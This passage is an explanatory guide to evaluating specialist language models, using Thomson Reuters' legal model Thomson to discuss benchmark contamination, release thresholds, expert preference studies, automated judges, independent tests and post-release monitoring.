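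The comparison with a general model goes out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest rival in Thomson's published scores. On 5 November 2026 it stood at 43.8 per cent on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an independent test of American legal research, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8. A specialist model that matched the best rival in August could therefore be well behind by November.

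Models also need to be compared under the same settings. LawNext noticed that Thomson Reuters' first benchmark results, in July, compared Thomson with GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode off, while Opus and Gemini had theirs on. The company replied that the slower reasoning run hadn't finished and that it didn't expect a dramatic change. In the later technical report, Chen and colleagues still show GPT-5.5 only without reasoning, at 75.9 overall against 78.5 for Thomson. In the same chart, reasoning added 0.6 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.5 for GLM-5.2, so it might or might not have closed the 2.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Thomson.

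### Keeping the final test unseen

A team that checks a test repeatedly during training tends to keep the changes that raise its score, even if it never trains on the questions. It therefore needs one set of tests for development and another for the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues used CapTrack during development and a separate suite at the end. Where the two share a benchmark, CapTrack usually contains only 10 to 15 per cent of that benchmark's questions.

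Two benchmarks are exceptions, because the final suite reuses CapTrack's examples for them. One of them, FollowBench, makes up half of the instruction-following category, in which Thomson scored 91.4, up from Qwen's 85.6 and higher than any other large model tested. On IFEval, the other half, Thomson scored 89.9, down from Qwen's 91.4. If the category weights its two tests equally, the FollowBench score must have risen from about 80 to about 93, and the whole gain came from the test whose examples the team had been monitoring. This doesn't prove that the team tuned the model to the test, and the small Thomson model hardly gained in the category. But IFEval is the safer guide to what a new user would find.

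The effect of leaked test questions depends on which training data contained them. If they were in the starting model's original data, both it and the specialist benefit, so the difference between their scores may still be fair. If they were in the specialist corpus, they inflate the apparent gain from further pre-training. Searching for runs of words shared by the test and the training data, as described earlier, catches only some leaks. A team can also write new questions to the same specification and have experts confirm that they are equally hard. If the model then scores much higher on the old questions, this suggests that they were in its training data.

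Private tests reduce the risk that a model has trained on the test questions. Experts at Thomson Reuters wrote more than 11,000 items for 20 internal benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues argue that outside companies can't have trained on unpublished questions. The company's own training data could still contain some of them. The entry for one internal test, 300 questions about attached documents, lists its source as a dataset named after GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used to train Thomson. Those questions may have been held back from training, but an outsider can't check. Testing a rival's model through its online service also discloses the questions to the supplier, so the contract should forbid training on them.

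### Setting limits that block release

The team should set a minimum score for each use before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to explain away a failure. In this invented example, a hospital has trained a specialist model for three uses. The figures are the percentage of answers without a serious error.

| Use | Test cases | Starting model | Current general model | Specialist | Minimum for release |
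|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising clinic letters | 400 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 93 |
| Answering questions about guidelines | 400 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 87 |
| Checking children's drug doses | 200 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 98 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 | None |

The specialist model has the best average score, 4 points above its starting model, and it meets the first two limits even allowing for sampling error. But it made 10 serious errors in 200 dose checks, while the starting model made 4. The hospital can release it for letters and guidelines but must block it for doses.

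Going back to the starting model for doses wouldn't be safe either. With 4 errors in 200 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below e, a team that finds no errors at all needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

cases. For a limit of 2 per cent, that is 149 cases without a single error. None of the three models has met this standard, so pharmacists should go on checking the doses. If the hospital retrains the specialist to fix the problem, it needs new dose questions for the next decision, because the old ones have become development material.

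### Thomson's expert study

Automatic scores do not always show whether an answer is useful to a professional. In Chen and colleagues' study, mentioned earlier, the 35 legal editors, who ranged from recent graduates to senior staff, wrote 2,009 legal requests and 1,026 general ones, of the kinds they would make at work. For each request, they saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from Thomson and one from a randomly chosen rival, and picked the better one or neither.

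| Rival | Legal: Thomson preferred | Legal: rival preferred | General: Thomson preferred | General: rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

The editors preferred Thomson in 53 to 62 per cent of comparisons across both kinds of request, and the rival in 29 to 33 per cent. Thomson's leads on legal requests are too large to be due to chance. If the general requests were divided evenly among the rivals, each rival was compared with Thomson on about 200 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the lead. Thomson's leads over Terra and Opus on general requests could therefore be due to chance.

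The study compares whole systems rather than the models alone. Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases and a Reuters news feed, while its rivals could search the web. A lawyer choosing between finished products may want this comparison, but it can't show whether further pre-training caused the difference in results.

The reduced versions of Thomson described earlier help show what some of its parts contribute. On legal requests, the full system clearly beat the version with only news search but tied with the model that had no tools or detailed instructions. The tie suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model would have beaten the rivals without its databases. Chen and colleagues compared the reduced versions only with the full Thomson, and a version that ties with it wouldn't necessarily beat the same rivals. In the separate test where every model had the same legal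 research tools, Opus 4.8 came out slightly ahead.

The editors also rated each answer's qualities on a scale that converts to 0–100. On legal requests, Thomson led by 5.1 to 9.5 points for completeness and 5.7 to 9.1 for usefulness, but for legal soundness it ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 ahead. The editors evidently preferred Thomson's answers because they were fuller rather than more often right. They also rated length, but the published breakdown omits it, so readers can't tell how much of the apparent completeness is extra text.

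Even with the names hidden, the expert judges may have recognised a system by its links to Westlaw. LawNext reports that the company chose the judges from its own lawyers and tax professionals. Links can also affect which answer someone prefers when the answers are equally accurate. Jonathan Choi, a law professor whose statement the company supplied, put hard corporate tax questions to Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude. All three answered correctly, and he preferred Thomson, particularly for its links to treatises.

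The testing was also weak for the document-review function, the first product to use the model. Only 5 per cent of the legal requests, or about 100, involved document analysis, which leaves about 20 for each rival. A team should choose expert questions that match the planned release, even if users ask other things more often.

In an earlier and much smaller study, from 2024, Lin and colleagues had ten geoscientists evaluate GeoGalactica. Because all ten judged the same answers, their ratings can show how far experts disagree, which Thomson's published preferences can't.

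A good study would combine the two designs by using many realistic requests and having several experts rate a shared portion of them. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with 5 to 10 varied and difficult examples. The experts judge these alone, then discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions, with a neutral expert settling any deadlock. They then rate the remaining examples independently, to avoid influencing one another, and review only the ones they disagree on.

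### How far automated judges agree with experts

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every version of a model, so most teams use another language model as a judge. Asking the judge for one overall mark works poorly. On legal questions with supplied documents, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between such marks and those of four experienced lawyers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 none. Measures based on shared wording did worse, at 0.11 and 0.12.

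Their own method, DeCE, reached 0.78. It starts from an expert's reference answer, divided into required points and merely helpful ones. The judge checks what share of the tested answer's claims are supported by the reference answer, and separately what share of the required points the tested answer covers. The separate figures distinguish a model that makes unsupported claims from one that leaves out required points. Experts who audited the checklists written by the judge found that about 12 per cent of the items needed revision.

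Even a correlation of 0.78 leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in the experts' marks unexplained. The result also comes from one kind of legal task with an expert answer to check against, and most questions in daily use have no such answer. A judge can rank two models correctly and still miss too many serious errors to enforce a 2 per cent limit on them. Before relying on a judge for a release decision, a team should have experts grade a sample of answers from each use and count how many serious errors the judge missed.

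A score built only from yes-or-no checklist items may miss errors that an experienced attorney would probably notice. In introducing its CoCoBench test, Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that an answer can name the right legal doctrine but misapply it, or cite a real case that doesn't support the point.

### Independent tests

At Thomson's launch, Gillin (2026) noted in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* that the results had not yet had extensive independent validation. The technical report, published that week, includes Vals AI scores of 73.4 per cent for legal research, mentioned earlier, 44.0 for tax and 39.0 for financial analysis. The legal score gives partial credit, whereas Vals AI's main measure counts an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement, because a legal answer with one critical omission can still look sound. Thomson's 73.4 therefore can't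 be compared with Gemini 4 Carbon's 55.8. Thomson was not among the 91 models on Vals AI's public list on 5 November.

It was also missing from the 33 models in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses private tasks from Harvey's benchmark. The leader there, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 per cent of the criteria but fully completed only 27.1 per cent of the tasks. Small failure rates multiply when a job has many parts. If a model meets each of k criteria with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

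$$p^k$$

If a model meets each of 35 criteria 96.3 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent, it will meet all 35 about 27 per cent of the time. Thomson's own published score of 85.7 on Harvey's benchmark is almost certainly a share of criteria met, so it is a poor guide to how often a lawyer could use the finished work unchanged.

Outsiders can examine the small model directly because Thomson Reuters released its weights for academic use. The release page, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, shows only the company's own scores. The model's legal average is 75.2, up from 72.7 for the starting model, but its score on English-language law-school questions, mostly about Swiss law, fell from 75.8 to 72.2. That fall may be due to chance, but independent testers could start by checking it. Thomson Reuters says academic benchmarking of the large model with partner institutions is under way.

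Comparisons in this field often leave products out. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, an October 2025 comparison on 200 American legal questions covered Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, but none of the market leaders. Where suppliers can choose whether to take part, buyers may have to run their own tests.

### Monitoring after release

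A cautious release limits the specialist model to tasks on which it has passed testing. Thomson began as the default model for Tabular Analysis, the document-review function in the CoCounsel Legal assistant. CoCounsel continues to use other models for other work, so the company has a narrow task to monitor. Customers' administrators can also switch Tabular Analysis to another model.

Large-scale review still needs people. If a firm asks 20 questions about each of 1,000 contracts, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time will give 200 wrong answers. The firm can have a lawyer check answers that fall below a tested confidence threshold, as well as answers to kinds of question known to be hard, such as those that require reconciling conflicting authorities. In Vals AI's research test, every model did worse on these questions, with an average pass rate of 20.7 per cent, compared with 28.4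 per cent overall.

Experts should check a random sample of answers as well as user complaints, because users miss convincing errors. The sample should include some answers that the model gave with high confidence. For each error, the team can record the subtopic, the document involved, and whether the error came from the search or the model. The team also needs to know the total number of answers in each subtopic. Otherwise, a subtopic with many answers can look worse than one with few answers but a higher error rate.

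*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) measured errors in live use. It studied AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians of possible mistakes, over 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians rated visits for errors, and clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study counted the clinicians' errors, which matter more to patients than the model's errors in isolation. The tool used a general OpenAI model, so the results aren't evidence for specialist training, but a hospital could evaluate a specialist model in the same way.

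Any change to the weights, instructions, search index or connected tools can alter the answers, so the release tests need repeating after each one. Thomson Reuters told LawNext that it had replaced its open starting model nearly half a dozen times during the project, and a buyer can't assume that one version's results apply to the next.

Tests need version numbers too. When Vals AI updated its set of Harvey tasks, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could meet and replaced a mismatched source document. Vals AI had also found a bug that hid tracked changes in Word files from the judges. It ran every model again from scratch and warned readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones.
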